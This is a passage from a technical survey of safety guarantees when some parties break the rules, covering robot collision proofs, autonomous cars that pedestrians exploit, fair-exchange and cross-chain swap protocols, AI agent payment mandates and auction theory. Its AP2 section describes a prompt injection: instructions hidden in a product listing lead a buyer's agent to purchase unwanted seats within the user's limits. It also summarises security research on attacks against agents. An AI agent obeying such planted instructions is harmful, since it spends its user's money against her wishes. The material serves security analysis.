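A safety proof still holds when an estimate is wrong if the estimate affects only efficiency. Parwana and colleagues designed their method this way. At every moment, the robot picks an action that is safe against the worst movement its neighbour could make within a known bound. The trust score changes only α, which sets how fast the robot may use up its safety margin. In their simulation, no collision occurred even though the pursuer began with a positive trust score.

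The proof relies on that bound, on perfect measurements and on robots that can accelerate without limit. Real brakes have limits, so misplaced trust matters. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and *h* is the gap. With α = 0.5 per second and a 20 m gap, the car may approach at up to 10 m/s, and at that speed it must brake at 5 m/s² to keep satisfying the condition. If trust has raised α to 1 per second, it may approach at up to 20 m/s and must then brake at 20 m/s², about twice what most cars can manage.

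The responsibility-aware proof is more fragile because it requires every car to do its share. Suppose an automated car relies on a human driver to contribute 0.1 m/s more to $\dot h$ than the driver does. The joint condition then falls short by 0.1 m/s. If the margin *h* may shrink at 0.5*h* per second, it can fall to −0.2 m. Cosner and colleagues define the margin as the predicted distance between the cars minus 0.4 m, so a predicted distance of 0.2 m would remain. An error above 0.2 m/s could reduce that distance to zero. Their training method also assumes that every recorded driver complied, so it treats a reckless driver as one with little responsibility, and the recordings alone can't show how often drivers fail to do their share.

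*Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences* (Lyu, Luo and Dolan, 2022) gives each robot a fraction of the rate at which the pair may approach each other, with a larger fraction for a more selfish robot. The proof relies on the two fractions adding up to one. If each robot assumes its fraction is 0.7, the total is 1.4 and that step fails. The robots still don't collide in this model, because the permitted speed shrinks in proportion to the margin between them and reaches zero when the margin does, but they approach 40% faster than intended. This result depends on both robots being able to change speed instantly and obeying the limits they have calculated.

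Other proofs allow an agent to overestimate the danger of another agent's action, but not to underestimate it. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) assigns each collision constraint to one robot of a pair. Its theorem requires that robot's estimate of the other's action to be at least as dangerous as the real action.

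There may also be no way to split responsibility that lets every robot meet its constraints. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) gives a method that finds the best split or shows that none exists. Each robot then acts on its own, but calculating the split takes information about all of them, which strangers on a road don't have.

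### Agents trained to different conventions

Better compliance doesn't help if the parties follow different rules. In a small experiment, researchers gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, extra training on driving conventions. One learned the US practice of moving right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned the Indian practice of moving left. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described each traffic scene, and the two copies chose what their cars should do.

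The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while base models without the special training failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The sample is small and newer models might communicate better, but the pair failed because each model followed its own country's rule, not because it lacked skill. The training that made each model more compliant at home made the pair worse together. A guarantee that assumes everyone complies therefore has to specify which convention they follow, since a car that crosses a border keeps its old convention unless somebody changes it.

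One party may also not know a convention that the others follow. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on a freeway to clear debris, a routine procedure in which patrol cars block every lane. A driverless Waymo taxi edged towards a gap between them. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, reports that officers had to block it with their cars, and that the agency had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California banned the taxis from its freeways that month over this and other incidents, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. Hogan was also confused by his first such roadblock, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police, since people who don't know a rule can often guess what others want.

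### Exploiting cars that always yield

Removing the doubt creates a different problem, because a pedestrian who is certain that a car will yield has *p* = 1 in the crossing calculation, so going first is worthwhile however small the delay it saves. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models this as the game of chicken. In the model, automated cars avoid risk, so pedestrians can behave "with impunity" and the cars lose time in urban traffic. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) gets a similar result in simulation, where pedestrians cross more often in front of automated cars because those cars tend to slow down.

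RSS has this weakness by design, because a car with priority must still brake, if it can, for somebody who pushes in. The safety guarantee still holds when people exploit this rule, but the car's progress depends on how many of them push in. A later section covers a similar problem for bargaining agents with known limits.

Some exploitation is clearly deliberate. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man in San Francisco who punched the windows of a Waymo for about six minutes while three passengers sat inside. The car drove off only when he stepped far enough away.

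Evidence from ordinary traffic is harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 706 cases from Waymo's recordings in which a human driver cut in ahead of the Waymo, and 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human driver.

| | Ahead of the Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
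| Median gap, similar speeds only | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers left less room in front of the Waymo, but they made fewer of the most extreme cut-ins. In about 91% of the cases involving the Waymo, the gap wasn't closing when the other car entered the lane. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car that won't resist, or may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably, in which case a smaller gap is less risky than it looks. Either way, a typical cut-in leaves the Waymo in a situation that is dangerous under RSS, because the parameters from the earlier braking example give a safe distance of about 12 m at these median speeds.

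Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 m, which protects the car but makes it even more accommodating. Caution can also be risky when other drivers don't expect it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, and in six of them another vehicle hit a yielding Waymo from behind.

Another proposed remedy is to make yielding uncertain. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a model called Sequential Chicken, in which both sides repeatedly choose between a slow and a fast speed as they approach. Each side becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that it won't. Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a real automated vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, the volunteers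 had to take tiny steps, and a passenger could cut the power.

The volunteers won 57% of the conflicts. They yielded more often at closer range, much as the model predicts, but within the last metre they nearly always yielded, compared with about half the time in the model. The best fit implies that they treated a collision as no worse than losing 3 seconds, while the vehicle's own controller assumed 100 seconds. The low figure makes sense because everyone knew the vehicle couldn't hurt them. Volunteers caused three emergency stops by deliberately testing the operator, and said afterwards that they would have been less aggressive without the safety device. So the experiment supports the general shape of the model but doesn't show how people behave when a car is dangerous.

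By the crossing formula, a car deters a pedestrian only if its chance of not yielding exceeds *d*/*L*, so the car must impose a milder penalty more often. If a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, any chance above five in a million deters someone who would save 5 seconds. If the only penalty is a near miss as unpleasant as losing 3 seconds, the car must refuse to yield more than a third of the time to deter someone who would save 1 second, and it can't deter anyone who would save more than 3. A car that sometimes refuses to brake for a person it could avoid also breaks the RSS rules, so it loses its no-fault guarantee in those cases.

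People also have to recognise automated cars to exploit them. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that pedestrians who can't tell whether a person or a computer is driving may wait until they are sure the car has seen them. Making the cars look ordinary would preserve that uncertainty, but it would also preserve the uncertainty that hinders cooperative road users. Another option is to make the cars drive more assertively within the rules, and SFist reports that Waymo's software has become somewhat more aggressive over the years.

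### Making compliance known

Where mutual doubt is the problem, a party can try to prove that it complies. The available means prove different things.

| Means | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light, gesture or unsigned message | Somebody sent it | Whether it is true, since a non-compliant party can send the same one |
| Digitally signed message | The holder of a particular key sent it, and nobody altered it | Whether the content is true and whether the sender will act on it |
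| Verified identity | Which agent or operator this is | How it will behave this time |
| Certificate | An authority checked a named version against named rules | Whether this vehicle still runs that version, with working sensors and brakes |
| Software attestation, a hardware-backed report of the running code | Which program the device is running | Whether its inputs are correct and its rules match yours |
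| Visible physical commitment | The party cannot cause the harm in time | What it will do afterwards |

Only a physical commitment removes the need for trust. If a car is stopped 10 m from a crossing and can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², it needs at least 3.2 seconds or so to reach the crossing. A pedestrian who can cross in 3 seconds therefore has a one-sided guarantee of safety, which holds whatever the driver intends.

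The other means can only raise the probability of compliance, and they must raise it to the crossing threshold to justify crossing. A certificate whose holders yield in 99.5% of encounters isn't enough when the threshold is 99.9%. Identity helps mainly over time, because it lets others keep a record and hold somebody liable. It is therefore a stronger deterrent to parties that expect to return.

Messages between vehicles can remove doubt about which rules the other party follows. Ozay proposes that neighbouring cars share what each needs to stay safe, so that all of them know their responsibilities. This fails if a message is false. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) estimates trust in a sender by checking whether its reports agree with physical laws and with other trusted agents. These checks can expose a false position but not a false promise to yield, because there is no action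 yet to compare the promise with.

If messages can get lost, A may not know whether B received its announcement, and B may not know whether A received the reply. No fixed number of acknowledgements makes both certain, but each only needs enough confidence to pass the crossing threshold. If each message has an independent 1 in 20 chance of being lost, at least one of three copies arrives with a probability of about 0.9999.

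Who can read the signal also matters. If a light shows everyone that a car is automated and always yields, pedestrians have reason to push in because they can be certain the car will let them. Automated cars can instead coordinate through signed messages that only other vehicles can read, which give pedestrians no information.

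## Exchanging assets with parties who may cheat

The traffic proofs assume that drivers comply and then show which guarantees still hold after a violation. Designers of exchange protocols assume from the start that the other side may cheat. Unlike a driver in dense traffic, a party to a trade has a safe way out, because it can keep its own property and be no worse off than before. The danger comes when property changes hands, since whoever delivers first can be cheated.

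### Why somebody must be trusted

In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner set three requirements for a fair exchange of digital items between two parties over a network. If both parties follow the protocol, want to complete the exchange and offer the items they described, each gets the other's item. A party that follows the protocol always finishes, either in success or in an abort. If somebody cheats, no honest party wins or loses anything valuable.

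No protocol that Alice and Bob run by themselves can meet all three. Two separate proofs show this, and Torabi Dashti and Mauw point out in a survey also called *Fair Exchange* that neither implies the other.

In 1980, Even and Yacobi gave the first argument that two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange by messaging only each other. Each message informs only the party that receives it, so one party, say Bob, must be the first to have enough information to reconstruct the other's item. Bob can then stop while Alice still lacks information she needs to reconstruct his. The argument holds even if every message arrives promptly.

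Pagnia and Gärtner proved the second result in 1999, for networks with no limit on how long a message may take. They showed that a fair exchange protocol would also solve consensus, the problem of getting separate computers to agree on one value. Earlier work had shown that consensus is impossible on such a network if even one computer may crash, so fair exchange is impossible there too, even if nobody is malicious. A party waiting for a reply can't tell a slow partner from a crashed one, so it never knows when to give up.

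The usual solution is a third party that both sides trust. In the simplest version, both send it their items, and it checks them and passes them on. In an optimistic protocol, Alice and Bob trade directly and call the third party only if something goes wrong. This works if the third party can produce the missing item itself or cancel the one already delivered, as a card company can cancel a payment. If it can do neither, it may still be able to award compensation, or the honest party may have to take its evidence to court. Pagnia and colleagues rank these remedies as weaker forms of fairness.

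Self-interest can sometimes replace trust. In an example from Torabi Dashti and Mauw, a passenger tears a 100-euro note in two and gives the taxi driver one half before the ride. The driver needs the other half, and the passenger gains nothing by keeping it. But a malicious passenger can still walk off with it, and a malicious driver can refuse to drive once the note is torn.

### A swap with a secret and two deadlines

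A blockchain is a public ledger of who owns what, kept jointly by many computers so that none of them can alter it alone. A smart contract is a program that runs on such a ledger and can itself own assets. Anyone can read its code beforehand, so two strangers can use it as their trusted third party. *The Smart Contract Model* (Amoussou-Guenou, Herlihy and colleagues, 2025) describes contracts this way. Because a contract can act as a trusted third party, the impossibility proofs don't rule out the protocols below.

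A contract on one blockchain can't detect what happens on another. If Alice's "apricot" tokens and Bob's "banana" tokens are on different chains, no single contract can hold both.

An atomic swap avoids this problem with a hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (Xue and Herlihy, 2021) describes the standard version. Let Δ be enough time for one party to change a ledger and the other to notice.

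1. Alice picks a secret and computes its hash. She puts her apricots into a contract that will give them to Bob if it receives the secret within 3Δ of the start, and will otherwise return them to her.
2. Bob sees this by time Δ. He puts his bananas into a contract with the same hash, which will give them to Alice if it receives the secret within 2Δ.
3. Alice sends the secret to Bob's contract by time 2Δ and gets the bananas. The secret is now public.
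4. Bob copies the secret to Alice's contract by time 3Δ and gets the apricots.

Either of them can stop at any point, with these results:

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both finish | Bananas | Apricots |
| Bob never deposits (step 2) | Apricots, returned at 3Δ | Bananas, which he never gave up |
| Alice never sends the secret (step 3) | Apricots, returned at 3Δ | Bananas, returned at 2Δ |
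| Bob never uses the secret (step 4) | Apricots and bananas | Nothing |
| Alice reveals the secret before Bob deposits | Nothing | Apricots and bananas |

In the last two rows, the party that departed from the protocol loses its tokens. A compliant party gets either the trade or its own tokens back, whatever the other party does, so the guarantee is one-sided.

The guarantee depends on the gap between the two deadlines. If both contracts expired at 2Δ, Alice could send the secret at the last moment, and Bob would learn it too late to use it. The extra Δ gives him time to use the secret. The proof assumes that the network records messages within Δ, instead of making an assumption about Alice's conduct. If congestion keeps Bob's message off the apricot chain for longer than Δ, he can lose his bananas even though he tried to follow every step.

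### A brokered sale

Many trades aren't swaps. *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* (Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira, 2019) gives the example of Alice, a ticket broker. Bob wants to sell two theatre tickets for 100 coins, and Alice knows that Carol would pay 101. The tickets and coins are on different blockchains. A swap wouldn't work because Alice owns neither asset at the start, so she can't commit either one.

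In a cross-chain deal, Bob puts the tickets into a contract on the ticket chain and Carol puts 101 coins into a contract on the coin chain. The contracts then record provisional transfers. Bob's tickets go to Alice and then to Carol, and Carol's coins go to Alice, who passes 100 of them to Bob and keeps one. Each party checks the result, and only Carol can judge whether these are the seats she wants. If all three vote to commit, the provisional transfers become final. Otherwise, Bob gets his tickets back and Carol gets her coins back.

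Herlihy and colleagues ask three things of a protocol for such deals:

1. **Safety:** every compliant party ends with an acceptable payoff.
2. **Weak liveness:** no asset of a compliant party stays in escrow (held by a contract) for ever.
3. **Strong liveness:** if all parties comply and are willing to accept their proposed payoffs, all the transfers happen.

Safety and weak liveness are one-sided guarantees, and strong liveness is an all-comply guarantee. Herlihy and colleagues set no limit on how many parties may deviate, because an honest majority is a reasonable assumption for a large network but not for three strangers in a single sale. They also don't assume that cheaters are rational, since a foreign power might pay to disrupt an economy.

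A party always accepts a payoff in which either all the agreed transfers happen or none do. It also accepts anything better, such as receiving the tickets for less, and it may declare some partial outcomes acceptable. Herlihy and colleagues don't require all-or-nothing outcomes because no protocol can enforce them on parties who cheat. In one of their examples, Alice brokers a currency trade between Bob and Carol, using her own reserves to save time, and then a virus makes her stop communicating with Bob. Bob gets his coins back, while Carol's half of the trade goes through. Both payoffs are acceptable, but Alice is left with a trade she never meant to make on her own account.

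### Two protocols and their timing assumptions

The first protocol requires that delays never exceed a known limit Δ. Each party signs a vote to commit, and a contract releases its asset only when it has votes from all three. Bob wants to be paid, so he posts his vote on the coin chain. Carol, who wants the tickets, sees his vote there and copies it to the ticket chain.

Fixed deadlines would fail here. If Alice votes on the coin chain at the last moment, Carol needs another Δ to copy the vote, so the ticket deadline must be at least Δ later than the coin deadline. If Alice does the same on the ticket chain, Bob needs the coin deadline to be at least Δ later than the ticket deadline. These requirements conflict, so the protocol makes the deadline for a vote depend on how many people have signed it. A contract accepts a direct vote up to Δ after the agreed start, a vote that one other person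 has forwarded up to 2Δ, and a vote that two others have forwarded up to 3Δ.

Safety follows from this rule. Suppose Carol complies and her coins leave escrow. The coin contract must have received every vote in time, meaning that each vote with *k* signatures arrived within *k*Δ. If Carol's signature is among them, she has already posted that vote on the ticket chain. If it isn't, she adds it and posts the vote there, and the ticket contract accepts a vote with *k* + 1 signatures for another Δ. The ticket contract therefore gets every vote too, and Carol gets her tickets.

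The second protocol has no fixed deadlines and allows for periods when messages take arbitrarily long, provided that delays eventually become bounded. The parties vote to commit or abort on one shared ledger, which records the order of the votes. A contract releases its asset when given proof that everyone voted to commit before anyone voted to abort. A party whose assets have been in escrow too long can vote to abort, but only after giving the others a fair chance to vote.

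| | Deadlines | Shared ledger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing assumption | Delays never exceed a known Δ | Delays may have no limit for a while, then settle |
| Strong liveness | Holds throughout | Holds only while the network is timely |
| Effect of a long attack on the network | A party may lose what it was due to receive | Assets stay in escrow until the attack ends |
| Who must be honest, besides the contracts' own chains | Nobody | Enough of the shared ledger's operators |

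No protocol can promise strong liveness under the weaker timing assumption, according to *Feasibility of Cross-Chain Payment with Success Guarantees* (2020). The design uses a shared ledger because, if a commit and an abort could be settled on different ledgers, nobody could tell which was settled first.

The second protocol protects Carol from any number of cheating traders only if few enough of the shared ledger's operators deviate. A typical shared ledger has 3*f* + 1 operators and works as long as no more than *f* of them deviate, so a ledger with four operators can tolerate one cheat. Even then, operators can make a deal abort by ignoring its votes. If the ledger instead uses Bitcoin's method, in which computers compete to add blocks, a trader can secretly prepare a block containing an abort vote while publicly voting to commit. The trader then has a proof of each outcome and can use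 them to collect the others' assets and reclaim its own. Waiting for more blocks makes this fraud more expensive, so valuable deals have to wait longer.

The first protocol protects only compliant parties, and an attack can make an honest party non-compliant. Suppose Bob uses Alice's and Carol's votes to claim his 100 coins, and an attack knocks both women offline before they can copy his vote to the ticket chain. The tickets return to Bob, and Carol has paid 101 coins and received nothing. The theorem still holds, because Carol deviated from the protocol by failing to forward a vote in time. Herlihy and colleagues recommend a Δ long enough to make such an attack too expensive, and mention services called watchtowers, which act for people who are offline. Anyone who states the guarantee to customers should add that the customer, or a watchtower, must be online and able to post for the whole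 commit phase.

### What an acceptable payoff leaves out

A longer Δ protects people who go offline but also keeps assets in escrow for longer. Under the safety definition, a party that gets its own tokens back counts as no worse off, however long it waited and whatever happened to the tokens' price. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues, who use a similar definition, say they treat transaction fees and wasted time as negligible.

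Traders can exploit the waiting time. In the two-party swap, Bob can watch the market after Alice has deposited her apricots. If their price falls, he can walk away at no cost, and she can't sell them until 3Δ has passed, which is 36 hours if Δ is 12 hours, as Xue and Herlihy suggest. If Bob does deposit, Alice gets the same choice and can leave his bananas in escrow for 12 hours. Xue and Herlihy call this a sore loser attack. It gives each side something like a free option, and when prices are volatile, each has a reason to wait as long as the deadlines allow.

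Their remedy is a premium, a deposit that a party forfeits if it walks away. But the contracts don't have enough information to assign blame. Suppose Bob's premium goes to Alice whenever her apricots stay unclaimed. This can happen because Bob left or because Alice kept her secret, and the apricot contract has no way to distinguish the two. So Alice deposits a premium on the banana chain that covers her own premium and Bob's, $p_a + p_b$, while Bob deposits only $p_b$. If Bob leaves after Alice has deposited her apricots, she gets $p_b$. If Alice leaves after Bob has deposited his bananas, she pays him $p_a + p_b$ and receives $p_b$, so he is $p_a$ better off. Either way, the compliant party is compensated without any contract having to determine fault. The last deadline moves from 3Δ to 6Δ to allow time for the deposits.

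Somebody still has to make the first deposit with no protection. Xue and Herlihy therefore protect large premiums with smaller ones. For a swap of assets worth \$1,000,000 on each side, with premiums of 1%, their formulas give these deposits:

| Stage | Larger deposit | Smaller deposit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First round | \$4 | \$1 |
| Second round | \$300 | \$100 |
| Third round | \$20,000 | \$10,000 |
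| The swap itself | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000,000 |

Three rounds reduce the unprotected amount from a million dollars to four. More rounds would reduce it further, but never to zero.

The premium compensates Alice for waiting but doesn't ensure that the trade happens. If the apricots lose 3% of their value after she deposits them, completing the swap costs Bob \$30,000, while walking away costs him only his \$10,000 premium, so he saves \$20,000 by leaving. Alice receives the premium, but she would have been \$20,000 better off if he had complied. Xue and Herlihy say that their main aim is to compensate honest parties, not to deter dishonest ones.

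The method also extends to the brokered sale, where one person's breach can force another to break a promise. If Bob never deposits the tickets, Alice can't pass them on and owes Carol a premium. Bob must therefore pay both Carol and Alice, so that Alice breaks even. These premiums add up along the chain, and if everyone trades with everyone else, a party's deposit can grow exponentially with the number of parties. Extra rounds of small premiums reduce this to linear growth.

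*4-Swap* (2025) combines assets and premiums so that the whole exchange takes four transactions. It shows that honest behaviour is a stable equilibrium, even if traders can bribe the people who run a blockchain. An equilibrium argument covers parties who pursue their own gain, but not those willing to lose money to cause harm. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues want compliant parties to be safe from any deviation, and they also want no coalition to be able to profit by deviating while the others comply. They include coalitions because one person may secretly control several of the parties.

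### From protocol to code

Researchers increasingly check these protocols by machine, but the checks cover different things. *Atomic Transfer Graphs* (2025) presents a framework that generates protocols from a description of the transfers people want, with security proved for the whole method. It also supports currencies such as Bitcoin that allow only simple payment conditions. *An EVM-Cosmos Bridge for Atomic, Semantic-Preserving Transfer of Environmental Tokens* (2026) reports a machine check of a protocol that combines hash locks with messages relayed between two unlike blockchains. The check covers the protocol's states and the steps between them but leaves the code for future work, so a programming mistake in a contract could still lose the tokens. The paper also mentions an earlier project by Marić and colleagues that did verify the code of a bridge between blockchains.

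Hash-lock proofs also assume that a token has the same meaning on both chains, which may not hold for the environmental tokens. A certificate might entitle its holder to something on one chain that the other chain's rules don't recognise. Both transfers could then succeed without giving the buyer what she paid for.

Contracts also can't hold physical goods. *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (2021) proves that, for rational parties, any escrow contract for selling a physical good must either rely on third parties or let at least one side extort the other. In a common design, both sides put down deposits that they recover only if both confirm the sale. A seller with less at stake can then refuse to confirm until the buyer pays extra.

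### What a payment mandate proves

AI agents have begun to buy goods, data and online services for people, and most of these purchases involve something that a contract cannot hold in escrow. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, relies instead on signed evidence called mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2 of the protocol, released in April 2026.

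A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the user authorised a purchase, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that she authorised the payment. Both contain a hash of the merchant-signed checkout, so nobody can attach them to a different cart. If the user is present, she approves the final cart on a screen that no language model controls. If she isn't, she signs an open mandate beforehand that sets limits and includes the agent's cryptographic key. The agent later signs the final mandates, and the merchant and payment companies must check that these mandates stay within her limits.

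Suppose Carol signs an open mandate for two tickets to the play at no more than 101 coins. A dishonest seller hides instructions in a listing, and her agent follows them and buys seats behind a pillar for 101 coins. Every signature is valid, the cart matches and the price is within the limit. In the brokered sale, Carol checked the seats herself before she voted, but here she has delegated that check to an agent that strangers can influence.

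| A valid mandate establishes | It leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| An authorised key signed it, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the screen showed the user what she was signing |
| It belongs to this cart and this amount | Whether the agent chose the cart on honest information |
| An absent user's limits cover the purchase | Whether those limits capture what she wanted |
| The user or her agent authorised the payment | Whether the goods will arrive |

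Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2, rate eight as high-risk in at least one setup, and demonstrate attacks that cover all eight. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed, so the attacks show what is possible but not how often it happens. They assume that implementations follow AP2's cryptographic rules, so an attacker can't forge a mandate and has to influence its contents through product listings, the agent's tools or messages from other agents.

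Earlier researchers found that attackers could also reuse AP2 mandates, either by replaying them or by attaching them to a different transaction. Version 0.2 added defences against replay. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports very similar flaws in x402, which builds payment into ordinary web requests. x402's reported volume exceeded 75 million transactions in 30 days, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

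Jiang and colleagues modelled AP2, x402 and two other payment protocols in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds counterexamples. They assume that an attacker controls the network, and they don't trust the buyer's agent, which may pick the wrong service, change details or repeat a request. They trust a wallet only for the terms it explicitly authenticates. A typical check is whether every delivered service was preceded by a settled payment for that same service. Of their 86 cases, 46 were already known or served to calibrate the models, and 40 were new findings.

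Many of the failures can occur without any invalid step, because a retry or two simultaneous sessions can combine correctly signed messages into a payment or delivery that the user never authorised. For each violation, Jiang and colleagues identified the missing link, added the smallest rule that supplied it and proved that the repaired protocol has the property in the model. An implementation has the property only if its code enforces the new rule and the model's assumptions hold.

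If Carol's tickets never arrive, she has to rely on a dispute, which Pagnia and colleagues rank as a weaker kind of fairness than one the system enforces. AP2 keeps the mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes, and they can help her show that she paid. If she complains about the seats behind the pillar, the same records help the seller by showing that she authorised her agent to buy within those limits.

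## Pricing and auctions when some parties ignore the rules

A swap protocol guarantees that a trader who follows it ends up with either the agreed goods or her own property, but the traders set the price themselves. In auctions and among competing shops, the harm usually comes from the price, and it often affects someone other than the party the rule protects. A bidder or seller who follows a rule can get everything it promises while someone else receives too little or pays too much.

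### A truthful bidder in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ana values a painting at 10 and bids 10. If the highest rival bid is 7, she wins, pays 7 and gains 3. If it is 12, she loses and pays nothing. She never pays more than 10, so she has a one-sided guarantee that she won't lose money, whatever the others bid.

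A bidder who values a painting at 10 can do no better than to bid 10, because her bid decides only whether she wins, while her rivals' bids set the price. If she bids less, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between her bid and 10, and she then misses a profitable purchase. If she bids more, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and her bid, and she then pays more than 10.

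The seller has no such protection. Suppose Ana values the painting at 10 and her two rivals value it at 9 and 4. If all three bid truthfully, Ana wins and the seller receives 9. But if Ana pays the first rival 2 to stay away and still bids 10, the price falls to 4. The seller loses 5, the rival gains 2, and Ana's gain rises from 1 to 4, even after subtracting the bribe.

Ana's guarantee doesn't ensure a good price either. A spiteful rival can eliminate nearly all her gain by bidding 9.99, and a seller can do the same with a fake bid. The guarantee also requires the auctioneer to charge the second-highest bid and Ana to know what the painting is worth to her. If she doesn't realize it is a forgery, she can lose money by bidding what she thinks it is worth.

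### Whose compliance incentive compatibility assumes

Economists call an auction or similar procedure incentive-compatible if reporting the truth is each participant's best choice. Write $u_i$ for participant *i*'s gain, $v_i$ for her true value, $b_i$ for any other report she could make, and $v_{-i}$ and $b_{-i}$ for the true values and the actual reports of everybody else. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility requires

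$$u_i(v_i, b_{-i}) \ge u_i(b_i, b_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } b_i \text{ and } b_{-i}.$$

Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that truth is best on average when the others are truthful:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[u_i(v_i, v_{-i})] \ge \mathbb{E}\,[u_i(b_i, v_{-i})] \quad \text{for every } b_i.$$

The dominant-strategy version assumes that the auctioneer complies, but nothing about the other participants. The Bayesian version also assumes that every other participant reports truthfully and that everyone has correct beliefs about how values are distributed.

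Suppose Ana and another bidder have values that are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 20. The bidder who reports the higher value wins and pays half of that report. Ana's value is 10. If the other bidder is truthful, her best report is also 10, which wins half the time and gains her 5 when it does. If the other bidder always reports 12, Ana never wins by telling the truth, but a report just above 12 would gain her almost 4.

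Neither definition rules out Ana's bribe, because both compare one participant's options while holding everybody else's conduct fixed.

### Allowing for a few faulty players

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, assumes that up to *k* of the *n* players may behave unpredictably, through error or malice, and that nobody knows who they are. In a *k*-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium, each player does best by following the suggested action as long as the other non-faulty players follow theirs, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do. This requirement ranges from an ordinary Nash equilibrium when *k* is 0, where nobody gains by departing alone, to a dominant strategy for every player when *k* is *n* − 1, as in the second-price auction.

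A player's own incentive to comply doesn't ensure a good result for the group, so Eliaz adds a second requirement. The outcome must remain one that the designer accepts even when up to *k* players depart from their suggested actions. He proves that a designer can achieve this with at least three players and

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}n - 1,$$

which allows three faulty players out of 10, or 23 out of 50. This threshold guarantee covers goals that meet two conditions. No single player may veto what all the others most want, and an outcome may stop being acceptable only if more than *k* players' preferences have turned against it.

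His theorem also assumes that the players know one another's preferences, which strangers at an auction usually don't. Without a special design, there may be no protection. *Fault tolerance in large games* notes that a Nash equilibrium in general guarantees nothing against irrational players or colluding groups, although large games have some built-in tolerance.

### What a no-regret pricing algorithm guarantees

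Shops that sell the same goods every day can adjust their prices with a learning algorithm. Regret measures how well such an algorithm did in hindsight. Over *T* rounds, let $u_t(p)$ be the profit that price *p* would have earned in round *t* against the prices the rivals actually charged, and let $p_t$ be the price the seller chose. Then

$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{T}\left[\max_p \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(p) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(p_t)\right].$$

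A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, whatever the rivals do. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that any such algorithm must choose partly at random, because an opponent who could predict every choice could make each one fail. The exponential weights algorithm gives each price a weight that grows with the profit it would have earned so far, and picks prices with probability proportional to weight. With *k* possible prices and a maximum profit of *h* per round, its expected regret is at most

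$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}.$$

With 100 prices and a maximum profit of 1 dollar, the bound is about 4.3 cents per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.43 cents after a million. It is another one-sided guarantee because it holds against any opponent.

A guarantee that a seller has no regret doesn't protect buyers. If a rival always charges 1 dollar, a seller who settles on 99 cents has no regret, and buyers pay 99 cents however little the good costs to make.

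Swap regret is a stricter measure than ordinary regret. It is positive if the seller would have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example in which one seller always charges 0.66. The other can recognise buyers who value both goods at no more than 0.5, and charges them 0.30 and everybody else 0.66. No single price would have earned the second seller more, so its ordinary regret is zero. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its swap regret is positive.

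### High prices without a threat

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a market where prices are high without either of the causes economists have usually given for high prices among competing algorithms: sellers threatening to punish anyone who undercuts them, or somebody failing to maximise profit.

Two sellers offer the same good, which costs nothing to make. In each round they choose prices at the same time, from a grid such as 1 cent to 1 dollar, and the buyer takes the cheaper offer. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the sale. In a single round, no Nash equilibrium uses a price above 2 cents, while a monopolist would charge 1 dollar. One seller, the learner, deploys a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, then picks a pricing policy to its own advantage.

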